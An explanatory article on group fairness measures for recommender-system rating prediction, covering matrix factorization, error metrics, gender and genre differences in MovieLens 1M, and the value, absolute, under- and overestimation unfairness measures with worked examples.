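# Group fairness measures for rating prediction

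## Rating prediction and why its errors differ between groups

A recommender system is software that suggests films, products, courses or jobs to its users. Many such systems depend on rating prediction, which means estimating the score a user would give an item they have not yet rated, usually from one to five stars. Group fairness measures compare the predictions, or their errors, between groups of people, such as women and men, or groups of items, such as romance and science fiction films. Researchers have proposed several families of these measures, and a predictor that does well on one can do badly on another. This happens because of how predictors estimate ratings, and because their errors can be larger for some people than for others even when every rating in the data is honest.

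### Filling in an almost empty grid

Rating data form a grid with one row per user and one column per item. In the invented grid below, a question mark means the user has not rated that film.

| | Sense and Sensibility | Independence Day | The Lion King | Braveheart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | ? | 4 | ? |
| Beth | 4 | 2 | ? | ? |
| Carl | ? | 4 | ? | 5 |
| Dev | ? | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Rating prediction replaces each question mark with a number. Ana and Beth both enjoyed *Sense and Sensibility*, and Beth gave *Independence Day* only two stars, so it seems reasonable to predict that Ana would rate it low too. Inferring one person's ratings from other people's is called collaborative filtering. Real grids are far emptier than this one. In MovieLens 1M, the film dataset used in much of the research on fairness, 95.53% of the cells have no rating, according to *N²* (2025), a paper on software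 for completing such grids.

The usual method is matrix factorization, which rose to prominence during the Netflix Prize, a contest with $1 million for the winner. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, described it on the basis of their own winning entries. Each user gets a vector, meaning a list of perhaps 20 to 100 numbers, and so does each item. The prediction for user *u* and item *i* is

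$$\hat r_{ui} = p_u \cdot q_i + b_u + b_i$$

The first term multiplies the user's vector $p_u$ by the item's vector $q_i$, entry by entry, and adds up the products to represent how well the film matches the user's taste. The offset $b_u$ is high for people who rate generously, and $b_i$ is high for films that most people like. Koren and colleagues also add the average of all ratings. In their example, that average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more than the average film, and a critical user called Joe tends to give 0.3 less than the average user, so the prediction is 3.9 before accounting for Joe's taste. If Joe's vector is (0.5, −0.2) and the film's is (0.8, 1.0), their product is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the prediction rises to 4.1.

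A computer searches for the vectors and offsets that minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual ratings, counting only the cells that contain a rating. A penalty on large values keeps the model from fitting the few known ratings too closely and predicting the unknown ones poorly.

The formula does not include a user's gender, but the vectors can still reflect differences in taste between women and men. When Koren and colleagues factorized the Netflix ratings, the most important dimension had lowbrow comedies and horror films aimed at a male or adolescent audience at one end, and serious films with strong female leads at the other.

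### Measuring the error

To find out how good a predictor is, researchers hold back some of the known ratings, fit the model to the rest, and compare its predictions with the ratings they hid. The hidden ones are the test ratings. Take three from the grid, with invented predictions:

| Test rating | Predicted | Actual | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, *The Lion King* | 3.5 | 4 | −0.5 |
| Beth, *Independence Day* | 4.0 | 2 | +2.0 |
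| Carl, *Independence Day* | 4.5 | 4 | +0.5 |

The signed error is the predicted rating minus the actual one, so a negative value means underestimation. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs: (0.5 + 2.0 + 0.5) / 3 = 1.0. Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error: √((0.25 + 4 + 0.25) / 3) = √1.5, or about 1.22. If all three predictions had been off by exactly one star, both figures would be 1.0. RMSE is higher here because squaring gives extra weight to the two-star error.

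Errors on real data are only somewhat smaller than in this example. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, studied 551 cases in which members of the film site MovieLens guessed their own rating of a film before seeing it and later rated it. The best machine forecast missed the later rating by 0.72 stars on average, and the members' own guesses missed by 0.61. Newer methods have not greatly outperformed matrix factorization. Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, trained a neural network on more than a million artificial grids and then applied it to film ratings without further fitting. Its RMSE on a small Netflix sample was 0.8666, against 0.8621 for matrix factorization with offsets. It did slightly better than matrix factorization on a MovieLens set of 100,000 ratings,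 and Saha and colleagues describe the overall result as a tie.

Saha and colleagues compute RMSE for each user and then average over users, so every user has the same weight. A single RMSE over all test ratings gives a user with 2,000 ratings a hundred times the weight of a user with 20. This matters for any comparison between groups, because the two calculations can give different results for the same model if one group rates more than another.

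### User groups, item groups and MovieLens 1M

A user group is a set of users who share some attribute, and an item group is a set of items that do. Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues (2022) reviewed 130 papers in *A Survey of Research on Fair Recommender Systems* and found user groups based on gender, age, race, income and how active people are on a site, and item groups based on genre, price, popularity and the gender of an item's maker. The choice of groups depends heavily on what data exist. More than a third of the papers used one of the MovieLens data sets.

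Studies of gender often use GroupLens' *MovieLens 1M Dataset* (2003). GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota, runs the MovieLens site and released the file as a stable benchmark. Xiong's *MovieLens 1m* reposts the documentation, which lists 1,000,209 ratings of about 3,900 films by 6,040 people who joined the site in 2000. All ratings are whole stars, and each user rated at least 20 films. Users reported their own gender (male or female only), age bracket and occupation, and nobody checked the answers. Women make up 28.3% of the users (1,709 women and 4,331 men) but supply a smaller share of the ratings, because men rate more films on average. *Investigating Potential Factors Associated with Gender Discrimination in Collaborative Recommender Systems* (2020) counts 602,881 ratings by men and 197,286 by women, apparently in the four-fifths of the data used for training,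 so women supply just under a quarter of those ratings.

Researchers still use the data, which are more than 25 years old. In *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026) ran their tests on MovieLens 1M and on artificial data modelled partly on it.

The best-known figures on gender and genre in these data come from *Beyond Parity* (Yao and Huang, 2017), which also proposed several of the measures now in common use. Yao and Huang picked five genres with a noticeable gender difference and kept only users who had rated at least 50 films in them.

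| Genre | Ratings per woman | Ratings per man | Women's average score | Men's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 54.79 | 36.97 | 3.64 | 3.55 |
| Action | 52.00 | 82.97 | 3.45 | 3.45 |
| Science fiction | 31.19 | 50.46 | 3.42 | 3.44 |
| Musical | 15.04 | 10.83 | 3.79 | 3.58 |
| Crime | 17.45 | 23.90 | 3.65 | 3.68 |

These numbers appear to describe only the 2,953 of 6,040 users left after that selection, so they overstate how much a typical member rates. A film can belong to several genres, and its ratings count in each.

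Women and men differ much more in what they rate than in the scores they give. The average man in this subset rated 62% more science fiction films than the average woman, but the average scores were 3.44 from men and 3.42 from women. Musicals show the largest difference in scores, about a fifth of a star, with 3.79 from women and 3.58 from men. Men also outnumber women, which widens the gap in total ratings. If women make up 28.3% of the subset too, they supply about 37% of its romance ratings but only a fifth of its science fiction ratings.

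### How honest ratings lead to unequal errors

Yao and Huang show that prediction errors can differ between groups even when the ratings are neither prejudiced nor careless. Their example is a system that recommends university courses by predicting how students would rate them, where few women study science. In 2010, women earned 18% of bachelor's degrees in computer science. They describe two kinds of imbalance, and in a simulation either one was enough to make the errors unequal.

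Population imbalance means that some kinds of user are rare in the data. Suppose ten women have rated a physics course. Eight don't enjoy science and give it 2 stars, and two enjoy it and give it 5. If their other ratings don't distinguish the two kinds of women, the model has to make the same prediction for all ten, and the average, 2.6, minimizes the squared error. That is 0.6 too high for the eight and 2.4 too low for the two. Now suppose the proportions are reversed among ten men, so that eight give 5 stars and two give 2. The best single prediction for them is 4.4. A man who loves physics gets a prediction 0.6 below his real opinion, while a woman who loves it just as much gets one 2.4 below hers, only because people like her are rarer among women. The errors still add up to zero within each group, so comparing the average errors of men and women would not reveal this difference.

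The penalty in the fitting procedure can widen the differences in error between groups. In Yao and Huang's version, it is equally strong for every user's vector, however many ratings the user has given. A user with few ratings has little data to offset the penalty, so their vector ends up close to zero. Their predictions then hardly differ from the film's general score, which comes mostly from the users who supplied most of the ratings.

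Observation bias means that some kinds of user seldom rate some kinds of item, even if there are many such users. Yao and Huang trace it partly to a feedback loop. A student who is never recommended a physics course will probably not take it or rate it, so the system never receives the rating that would have corrected its prediction. The film grid has the same problem. Once the researchers hide the ratings that Beth and Carl gave *Independence Day*, the only rating left for it is Dev's 5, and the training data contain no woman's rating of the film. It is therefore unsurprising that the prediction for Beth, who gave it 2, is 4.0.

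Population imbalance and observation bias need different fixes. Enrolling more women who like science would correct a population imbalance, but it would do little about observation bias if the new students also stayed away from physics. MovieLens 1M has both problems, since it includes fewer women than men and the women rate science fiction less often. Some of that difference in ratings reflects taste, because people mostly rate what they chose to watch, and they choose what they expect to like. Ratings are therefore missing not at random, and a low count does not prove that a system has steered anyone away from a genre.

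### What a measure can compare

A fairness measure for rating prediction can compare groups by their predicted ratings, by the direction of the errors or by the size of the errors. These give quite different results on the three test ratings above. The average prediction is 3.75 for the two women and 4.5 for Carl, a gap of 0.75 in his favour. Their actual ratings averaged 3 and his was 4, so the actual gap was wider. The average signed error is +0.75 for the women and +0.5 for Carl. This difference is fairly small because Ana's underestimate cancels part of Beth's overestimate. Without the signs, the average error is 1.25 for the women and 0.5 for Carl, so by this measure the women are served much worse.

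Each comparison corresponds to a different harm. Lower predicted ratings for a group can mean that the system denies its members an opportunity, as when women see fewer science courses than men. Whether this is wrong depends on what causes the difference. Vassøy and colleagues give career recommendations as an example where one may regard old data as biased and expect the groups' real preferences to be more similar than the data suggest. Where differences in taste are more stable, they think it may be better to trust the data and require the system to perform equally well for each group.

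Underestimating and overestimating a rating harm people in different ways. Yao and Huang point out that underestimation could keep a top student from a subject she would excel in, whereas overestimation wastes people's time on recommendations that do not suit them. A large error in either direction means poor service. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, gives the example of a job site whose suggestions are constantly irrelevant for some groups, which makes it harder for their members to find work than for everyone else.

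With films, the stakes are lower and harm is harder to define. Deldjoo and colleagues ask what would make a film recommendation unfair, and they doubt that a system is unfair merely because it predicts better for active users, who have given it more data. When the groups consist of items, the people at risk are usually makers or sellers, whose products rank lower in users' lists when the predicted ratings are too low.

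## Comparing the average ratings predicted for each group

The simplest group measure leaves the errors out and compares only the predictions. The predicted-rating gap, which Yao and Huang call non-parity, is the absolute difference between the average ratings predicted for two groups, A and B:

$$\text{gap} = |\bar y_A - \bar y_B|$$

A smaller gap between the two groups' average predicted ratings counts as fairer. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (2022) calls this measure "absolute difference", and *HyperFair* (2020) describes rules that bring the two averages closer in a recommender built from logical rules. Calculating the gap requires no actual ratings, so a site can do it for films nobody has rated yet.

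Equal averages can hide very different predictions. Suppose a model makes four predictions for women and four for men:

| | Predictions | Average | Share at or below 2 | At or below 3 | At or below 4 | At or below 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Men | 2, 2, 5, 5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Difference | | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The gap is zero, but a site that recommends everything predicted at 4.5 or above would show the men half of these films and the women none. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance picks up this difference. In the definition given by *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023), it is the largest difference between the groups' cumulative distributions:

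$$\text{KS} = \sup_x |F_A(x) - F_B(x)|$$

$F_A(x)$ is the share of group A's predictions at or below $x$, so the KS distance in the table is 0.5. This is also the largest difference any cutoff could produce between the shares of items recommended to the two groups.

The KS distance doesn't measure how many stars separate the groups. If every woman gets 3.5 and every man 3.6, the distance is 1, its maximum, although the gap is a tenth of a star. Some researchers therefore use the area between the two cumulative curves, which they also call KS. This area is measured in stars and is at least as large as the predicted-rating gap. In the table it is 1 star.

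### Recommendation independence

In *Recommendation Independence*, Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2018) require predicted ratings to be statistically independent of a chosen feature, meaning that the whole distribution of predictions, not just the average, is the same whatever value the feature takes. The feature can belong to the user, such as gender, or to the item, such as whether a film came out before 1990.

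Deleting the feature from the data does not achieve this. *Beyond Personalization* (Abdollahpouri et al., 2019) gives the example of job applicants whose home addresses reveal their race because different races live in different areas. User vectors in matrix factorization can reveal gender in the same way.

Kamishima and colleagues instead change what the model minimizes during training:

$$\text{prediction error} - \eta \cdot \text{independence} + \text{penalty on large values}$$

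The parameter $\eta$ sets how much accuracy can be traded for independence. The model has separate vectors and offsets for each value of the feature, so it can adjust the two groups' predictions separately. Kamishima and colleagues score independence in three ways, each of which amounts to penalizing a difference between the groups.

Mean matching, which preceded the other two methods, penalizes the squared gap between the groups' average predictions, $(m_A - m_B)^2$, where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the averages for groups A and B. This penalty is zero for the women and men in the table, which illustrates why the later methods were developed.

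Distribution matching penalizes the Bhattacharyya distance, which grows as two distributions overlap less. Kamishima and colleagues treat each group's predictions as a normal distribution with variance $V$, which gives

$$\frac{(m_A-m_B)^2}{4(V_A+V_B)}+\frac12\ln\frac{V_A+V_B}{2\sqrt{V_AV_B}}$$

The first term is zero. The women's variance is 0.25 and the men's is 2.25, so the second term is ½ ln(2.5/1.5), or about 0.26.

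The last penalty is the mutual information between prediction and group: how much uncertainty about a predicted rating disappears once you know the group. For normal distributions it is

$$\tfrac12\ln V-\sum_s \Pr(s)\,\tfrac12\ln V_s$$

where $V$ is the variance of all predictions together and $\Pr(s)$ is group $s$'s share of them. Here $V$ is 1.25 and the result is again 0.26. The two penalties coincide whenever the groups have equal sizes and equal means.

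Neither measures anything beyond the mean and the variance. If the women's predictions are 2, 4, 4, 4 and the men's are 3, 3, 3, 5, both groups have a mean of 3.5 and a variance of 0.75. All three penalties are zero, but the KS distance is 0.5.

*Independence Enhanced Recommender System by a Post-Process Approach* (Kamishima and Akaho, 2016) reports results for mean matching on three data sets: MovieLens 1M, 8.2 million film ratings from the site Flixster, and a survey in which 5,000 people each rated 10 of 100 kinds of sushi. Its "KS" is the area between the curves.

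| Data and feature | MAE, ordinary model | MAE, means matched | Area, ordinary model | Area, means matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, film from before 1990 or not | 0.687 | 0.697 | 0.166 | 0.027 |
| MovieLens, user's gender | 0.691 | 0.694 | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| Flixster, film among the 1% most rated | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.142 | 0.017 |
| Sushi, user a teenager or not | 0.918 | 0.926 | 0.245 | 0.026 |
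| Sushi, user's gender | 0.922 | 0.925 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| Sushi, seafood or not | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.331 | 0.200 |

In four of the six settings the area shrank by more than 80%, and the error never rose by more than 2%. The exception was Seafood, where well over half of the difference remained. Unequal variances do not seem to explain this, because Kamishima and Akaho also rescaled each group's finished predictions to a common mean and standard deviation, which still left an area of 0.229. The cause may be the shape of the distributions or a difference between the training and test ratings.

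The gender row for MovieLens is the most relevant to the studies of women and men. The area is at least as large as the gap, so the ordinary model's average predictions for women and men differed by at most 0.032 stars. Yao and Huang found a gap of 0.036 on their five genres, so mean matching had very little to remove there.

Kamishima and colleagues report that, for the 2018 penalties, accounting for variance removes the feature's influence more thoroughly than matching means alone. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey that reviews their experiments, reports that all three penalties achieved independence with a small loss of accuracy. However, *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Boratto, Fenu and colleagues, 2022) re-tested the method alongside seven others and found that only a few of the eight reduced unfairness substantially.

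### What a gap is made of

A group's average prediction equals its average actual rating plus its average signed error. The gap between two groups is therefore

$$|(\text{actual}_A-\text{actual}_B)+(\text{error}_A-\text{error}_B)|$$

For Carl and the two women in the first section, the two differences are 1 star and −0.25, which add up to the gap of 0.75. The formula also shows that if two groups' actual ratings differ, a model can close the gap only by making different errors for them. A small gap can therefore require large value unfairness, which compares signed errors.

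Groups' actual ratings can differ because the groups score the same items differently, because they rate different items, or both. Suppose everyone who sees one film gives it 4 stars and everyone who sees another gives it 3. Eight of ten women rate the first film and two rate the second, while two of ten men rate the first and eight rate the second. A model that predicts every rating perfectly has an average prediction of 3.8 for the women and 3.2 for the men. The gap between the averages and the KS distance are both 0.6, even though women and men give each film the same rating.

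Averaging over every cell of the grid, rated or not, would bring this gap to zero, but most of the averaged predictions could not be checked against actual ratings. Comparing the groups film by film avoids this problem, as long as both groups have rated each film.

The same effect helps to explain the release-year result. Kamishima and Akaho note that old films tend to have high ratings because people still watch only the good ones. Hardly anyone now watches the bad films of the 1960s, so they get few ratings.

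Yao and Huang's genre figures roughly show why women's and men's average ratings differ. Across their five genres, counting a film once in each genre it belongs to, women's ratings average 3.56 and men's 3.50. If men had rated the genres in the same proportions as women, their average would have been 3.52. So about two thirds of the small difference comes from women scoring films higher within a genre, and the rest from women rating more romances and musicals and fewer action films.

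Yao and Huang's simulation of course ratings can be used to estimate all three parts, because they chose the students' true preferences. On a scale from −1 to +1, ordinary matrix factorization produced a gap of 0.362 in their most unbalanced setting, where four fifths of the women do not enjoy science and four fifths of the men do. If the three kinds of course were equally common, their published probabilities imply that perfect predictions would have a gap of 0.24 across every student and course, and 0.29 across only the courses each student had not rated. So roughly 0.24 of the measured gap reflects taste, 0.05 the choice of courses, and 0.07 the model's errors. Yao and Huang caution that a high gap in such data does not necessarily indicate unfairness.

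### Whether predictions ought to be equal

Yao and Huang go further and reject equal predictions as a general goal. They argue that parity is appropriate only when preferences are unrelated to the group. Gender, race and age influence what people like, so enforcing parity could seriously damage the recommendations.

The argument for parity is that the recorded ratings may be unfair or unreliable. Abdollahpouri and colleagues contrast independence, which allows for this possibility, with the requirement that errors should not depend on the group, which assumes the ratings are fair and reliable. Their example is job recommendation in which members of a minority have received lower ratings than their ability deserved. A model that predicted those ratings perfectly would meet the requirement on errors, but it would repeat the injustice.

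Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, try to state exactly what a defender of parity has to assume. They suggest that the natural rule is to require parity if the groups were born with equal potential and the differences in the data come from either biased measurement or unjust circumstances. In an example they take from the philosopher Reuben Binns, women's credit records look worse than men's. The cause may be biased measurement, because lenders excused men's late payments, or it may be circumstances, because more women are single parents, which makes repayment harder.

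Not every difference in circumstances is unjust. Hertweck and colleagues mention the view that parents do no wrong by reading bedtime stories to their children, even if the habit is more common in some cultures and gives those children an advantage. They also present two counterexamples to the rule and conclude that knowing whether the differences are just is not enough to decide whether to require parity.

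Yao and Huang have the stronger argument for films. A rating records how much someone liked a film, and the viewer is the best judge of that. If women really enjoy musicals more, a model that predicts the same scores for both sexes will be wrong about at least one of them. Their warning about damage to accuracy is harder to confirm on MovieLens, where matching the means for women and men raised the MAE by only 0.003, but that is probably because the overall gap was so small. Independence can also be useful for films for reasons unrelated to injustice, since Abdollahpouri and colleagues point out that users who already know the popular films may want recommendations that ignore popularity.

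Parity is harder to judge for courses. Yao and Huang attribute the shortage of women who succeed in science to systemic bias or other problems in society, so a defender of parity would object to the very part of their simulated gap that counts as taste. They also concede that a student's rating may depend on whether a course is welcoming. A woman's two-star rating of a physics course may reflect the class more than the subject. But raising the predicted rating would not make the class more welcoming, and the next woman to take the course might dislike it just as much. Parity makes more sense for a system meant to suggest subjects in which a student could do well than for one meant to predict how much she will enjoy a particular course as it is now taught.

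Parity over a whole catalogue does not prevent a system from steering groups toward different items. Suppose a catalogue has equal numbers of science and arts courses, and a system predicts 2 stars for science courses and 4 for arts courses for every woman, and the reverse for every man. Half of each group's predictions are 2s and half are 4s, so the gap between the group averages and the KS distance are both zero. The predictions satisfy recommendation independence with respect to gender, but the system steers all the women toward arts courses and all the men toward science courses. The 2-star gap appears only when science or arts courses are compared separately.

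The case for parity is strongest in hiring, where the scores are other people's judgements of the applicants. Hertweck and colleagues describe a rule of thumb from 1978 United States guidelines, under which an employer may be liable for discrimination if one group's hiring rate is less than four fifths of another's. But groups with the same average score can have different hiring rates. If the predictions in the first table were scores for job applicants and the employer hired everyone above 4.5, half the men and none of the women would be hired, although the predicted-rating gap would be zero.

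## Comparing over- and underestimation between user groups

The predicted-rating gap doesn't depend on the actual ratings, so it can be large even for a model that makes no errors, as in the example with two films. Yao and Huang proposed four measures that compare the groups' errors, so a perfect model scores zero on all of them. They adapted the idea from a rule for yes-or-no decisions that Moritz Hardt and colleagues published in 2016. Under that rule, people who merit the same decision must have the same chance of getting it, whatever their group. One reviewer of Yao and Huang's paper noted that the approach would suit any prediction on a numerical scale, not just recommendation. *New Fairness Metrics for Recommendation that Embrace Differences* (Yao and Huang, 2017), an earlier workshop version of the paper, cites a related 2013 method for linear regression that requires both the average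 prediction and the average error to be the same across groups.

### From individual errors to four scores

All four measures start from the average signed error of each group on each item. Suppose the test ratings for one film come from two women and two men:

| | Predicted | Actual | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | 3.0 | 4 | −1.0 |
| Second woman | 4.0 | 4 | 0 |
| First man | 4.0 | 3 | +1.0 |
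| Second man | 4.0 | 4 | 0 |

The women's average signed error, $a$, is −0.5, and the men's, $b$, is +0.5. The women liked the film more than the men (4.0 against 3.5), but the model predicts the reverse. These averages include only people who rated the film. *FairRoad* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reuses the measures and makes this explicit in its notation.

Value unfairness is the distance between the two averages. With $n$ items, and $a_j$ and $b_j$ for the groups' average signed errors on item $j$, it is

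$$U_{\text{value}} = \frac1n\sum_j |a_j-b_j|$$

The film contributes |−0.5 − 0.5| = 1.0. Value unfairness is highest when a model overestimates one group and underestimates the other. Yao and Huang's example is a system that recommends science courses to men who aren't interested in science and fails to recommend them to women who are.

Absolute unfairness drops the signs before comparing the groups:

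$$U_{\text{absolute}} = \frac1n\sum_j \big||a_j|-|b_j|\big|$$

The film contributes |0.5 − 0.5| = 0, because the model is off by half a star on average for both groups.

The other two measures count errors in one direction only. Underestimation unfairness compares how far the predictions fall short for each group, and a group whose average prediction is too high counts as zero. Overestimation unfairness does the reverse:

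$$U_{\text{under}} = \frac1n\sum_j \big|\max(0,-a_j)-\max(0,-b_j)\big|$$

$$U_{\text{over}} = \frac1n\sum_j \big|\max(0,a_j)-\max(0,b_j)\big|$$

Here $\max(0,x)$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The model underestimates the women's ratings by 0.5 and the men's by 0, so the film's underestimation unfairness is 0.5. The model overestimates the men's ratings by 0.5 and the women's by 0, so the film's overestimation unfairness is also 0.5.

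The table below adds three more invented films, with the first as film A.

| Film | Women's average error | Men's average error | Value | Absolute | Under | Over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | +0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | +1.5 | +0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| C | −0.2 | +0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| D | +2.0 | +2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.525 |

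### Two numbers per item

In every row of this table, value unfairness is the sum of underestimation and overestimation unfairness, and absolute unfairness is the difference between them. This is true for any pair of errors. To see why, write $a^+$ for $\max(0,a)$, the amount by which the model overestimates a group, and $a^-$ for $\max(0,-a)$, the amount by which it underestimates the group. Then $a = a^+ - a^-$ and $|a| = a^+ + a^-$, so

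$$a-b = (a^+-b^+)-(a^--b^-)$$

$$|a|-|b| = (a^+-b^+)+(a^--b^-)$$

If $a$ is larger than $b$, its positive part is at least as large as $b$'s and its negative part is no larger. The first bracket is then zero or positive and the second is zero or negative. If $b$ is larger, the signs are the other way round. The two brackets therefore never pull in the same direction, so subtracting one from the other adds up their sizes, and adding them leaves the difference between their sizes. Those sizes are the item's overestimation and underestimation unfairness, which gives

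$$\text{value} = \text{over} + \text{under}, \qquad \text{absolute} = |\text{over} - \text{under}|$$

It follows that absolute unfairness can never exceed value unfairness, and that an item's over- and underestimation scores determine its other two scores. The sum still holds after averaging over items, so a published value unfairness score should equal the over- and underestimation scores added together, as long as all the averages cover the same items. However, average absolute unfairness need not equal the difference between the average over- and underestimation scores. If one film has an overestimation unfairness of 0.5 and no underestimation unfairness, and another film has the reverse, both averages are 0.25 and their difference is zero, but the average absolute unfairness is 0.5. A table of all four averages therefore contains three independent numbers.

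### The sum in published tables

Farnadi, Kouki and colleagues (2018), in *A Fairness-aware Hybrid Recommender System*, published all four scores for eight models, which they tested on nearly the same part of MovieLens 1M as Yao and Huang. Some of the models are matrix factorization and others predict ratings from logical rules. Five of the eight are enough to show the pattern:

| Model | Under | Over | Under + over | Value | "Balance" |
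|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User and film averages only | 0.104 | 0.280 | 0.384 | 0.385 | 0.192 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.139 | 0.256 | 0.395 | 0.395 | 0.198 |
| The same, trained to shrink the predicted-rating gap | 0.145 | 0.252 | 0.397 | 0.396 | 0.199 |
| The same, trained to reduce value unfairness | 0.140 | 0.250 | 0.390 | 0.390 | 0.197 |
| Rules based on similar users and films | 0.210 | 0.144 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0.177 |

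The sum matches the value score to within 0.001 in all eight rows, which is as close as rounding allows.

Farnadi and colleagues introduced the "balance" score in the last column. They define it as the average of underestimation and overestimation unfairness, which makes it half of value unfairness. The published figures match this to within 0.001, except for one printed as 0.197 that should be 0.195. Balance therefore adds no information beyond value unfairness, but they list the two as separate measures on which their rule-based models beat matrix factorization, so they count one result twice.

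They also write that overestimation unfairness rises when underestimation unfairness falls, and vice versa. That would follow only if value unfairness stayed the same. In Yao and Huang's simulation of course ratings, adding value unfairness to the training objective lowered both overestimation and underestimation unfairness.

The sum works less well in Yao and Huang's own tables:

| Data and training | Under | Over | Under + over | Value |
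|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, ordinary model | 0.107 | 0.544 | 0.651 | 0.649 |
| Simulation, trained to reduce absolute unfairness | 0.135 | 0.400 | 0.535 | 0.535 |
| Simulation, trained to reduce value unfairness | 0.063 | 0.199 | 0.262 | 0.245 |
| MovieLens, ordinary model | 0.107 | 0.153 | 0.260 | 0.234 |
| MovieLens, trained to reduce value unfairness | 0.102 | 0.148 | 0.250 | 0.223 |
| MovieLens, trained to shrink the predicted-rating gap | 0.110 | 0.152 | 0.262 | 0.236 |

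In the simulation, the two sides of the equation are nearly equal for most models. On MovieLens, the sum is too high by 0.025 to 0.027 for all six models. Random variation between trials cannot cause this difference, because the equation holds exactly within each trial and therefore also for the average over trials.

The smoothing that Yao and Huang use in training also cannot explain why the published value unfairness scores are lower than the sum of the overestimation and underestimation scores. To make the measures easier to minimize, they replace each difference below 1 with its square. If they had also reported smoothed scores, value unfairness would be at least as high as the sum, since $(x+y)^2$ is never less than $x^2+y^2$ for positive numbers.

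A more likely cause is the order of the calculation. Suppose the women's errors on a film are +1 and −1 and both men's errors are 0. Both groups then have an average error of zero, so the film scores zero on all four measures under Yao and Huang's formulas. But a program could split each person's error into its positive and negative parts before averaging. The women would then have average overestimation and underestimation of 0.5 each, and the men would have neither, so the two scores would add up to 1 while value unfairness stayed at zero. Calculated this way, the sum can be higher than value unfairness but never lower, which fits all twelve models in the two tables. It would also help explain why discrepancies are smaller in the simulation, where Yao and Huang compare predictions with the students' expected ratings. Those ratings contain no random variation, so errors within a group probably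 have the same sign more often.

Nothing published confirms this. Both versions of the paper give formulas that average first. They also report the same MovieLens figures, although the workshop version describes them as averages of three trials and the later one as averages of five. Yao's doctoral dissertation, *Evaluating, Understanding, and Mitigating Unfairness in Recommender Systems* (2021), repeats the figures for the four measures without comment. The paper does not link to any code, and Yao and Huang do not appear to have released it publicly. Farnadi and colleagues must have had some version, though, since they report running the models with the default settings. The unexplained mismatch is about a tenth of the value score, and larger than any change that training produced in value unfairness on MovieLens.

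### Errors that cancel within an item

Absolute unfairness averages a group's errors on each item before dropping their signs, so positive and negative errors can cancel. If a model is off by +2 for one woman and by −2 for another on the same film, the women's average error on that film is zero, as if both predictions had been perfect. The measure therefore doesn't always reflect the quality of prediction for each group, although Yao and Huang describe it as a summary of that quality.

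Their illustration has this problem. They suppose that predictions for female students are off by 2 points in either direction, while those for male students are within 1 point of the true ratings, and conclude that absolute unfairness is high while value unfairness may be low. Their formula makes this combination impossible. If the women's errors of +2 and −2 concern the same course, they cancel and both scores are low. If the model predicts 2 points too high for all the women on one course and 2 too low for all of them on another, the errors don't cancel. If the men's predictions are 1 point too high on both courses, absolute unfairness is 1 for each course, and value unfairness is 1 for the first course and 3 for the second.

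The dissertation leaves out the example and describes absolute unfairness more accurately, as the size of the systematic deviation for each group. Other researchers had already adopted the original interpretation. Farnadi and colleagues write that absolute unfairness becomes large if one group consistently gets more accurate recommendations, and Fang and colleagues describe it similarly.

A reviewer of Yao and Huang's paper objected before publication that, because all the measures compare averages, one can easily imagine a model that passes them all but predicts terribly for one group and very well for the other. The reviewer thought measuring accuracy for each rating would be closer to Hardt and colleagues' rule.

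The obvious repair is to drop the sign of each person's error before averaging. Take errors of +2 and −2 for two women and +1 and −1 for two men:

| | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average signed error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average error ignoring signs | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The repaired absolute unfairness is 1 and value unfairness is 0, the combination Yao and Huang had in mind. The repaired measure can exceed value unfairness, so it provides information that the other three scores do not.

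However, the repaired measure also responds to differences in error that no model could avoid. If women disagree about a film more than men do, and their other ratings don't explain why, even the best possible predictions will have larger errors for women. The original measure is unaffected by this disagreement, which is an advantage when checking whether a model is systematically wrong about a group.

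Even the repaired measure cannot detect the unfairness in the earlier physics course example, in which the model underestimates the women who love physics by far more than the men who love it. The average signed error is zero for both groups, so all four original measures are zero. The average absolute error is 0.96 for both groups, so the repaired measure is zero too. The difference appears only when comparing women and men who gave the same rating, which is the comparison suggested by Hardt and colleagues' rule.

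### Errors that both groups share

Film D in the table of invented films scored zero on every measure, although the model overestimated everyone's rating of it by two stars. Yao and Huang state that value unfairness is small when the errors for both groups have the same direction and size. That is reasonable for a measure of the difference between groups, but the scores therefore give little information about a model's accuracy.

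Value unfairness ignores shared errors completely. Suppose a model predicts the same rating $c$ for everyone who sees a film. If the women's actual average is $r_A$ and the men's is $r_B$, then

$$|a-b| = |(c-r_A)-(c-r_B)| = |r_A-r_B|$$

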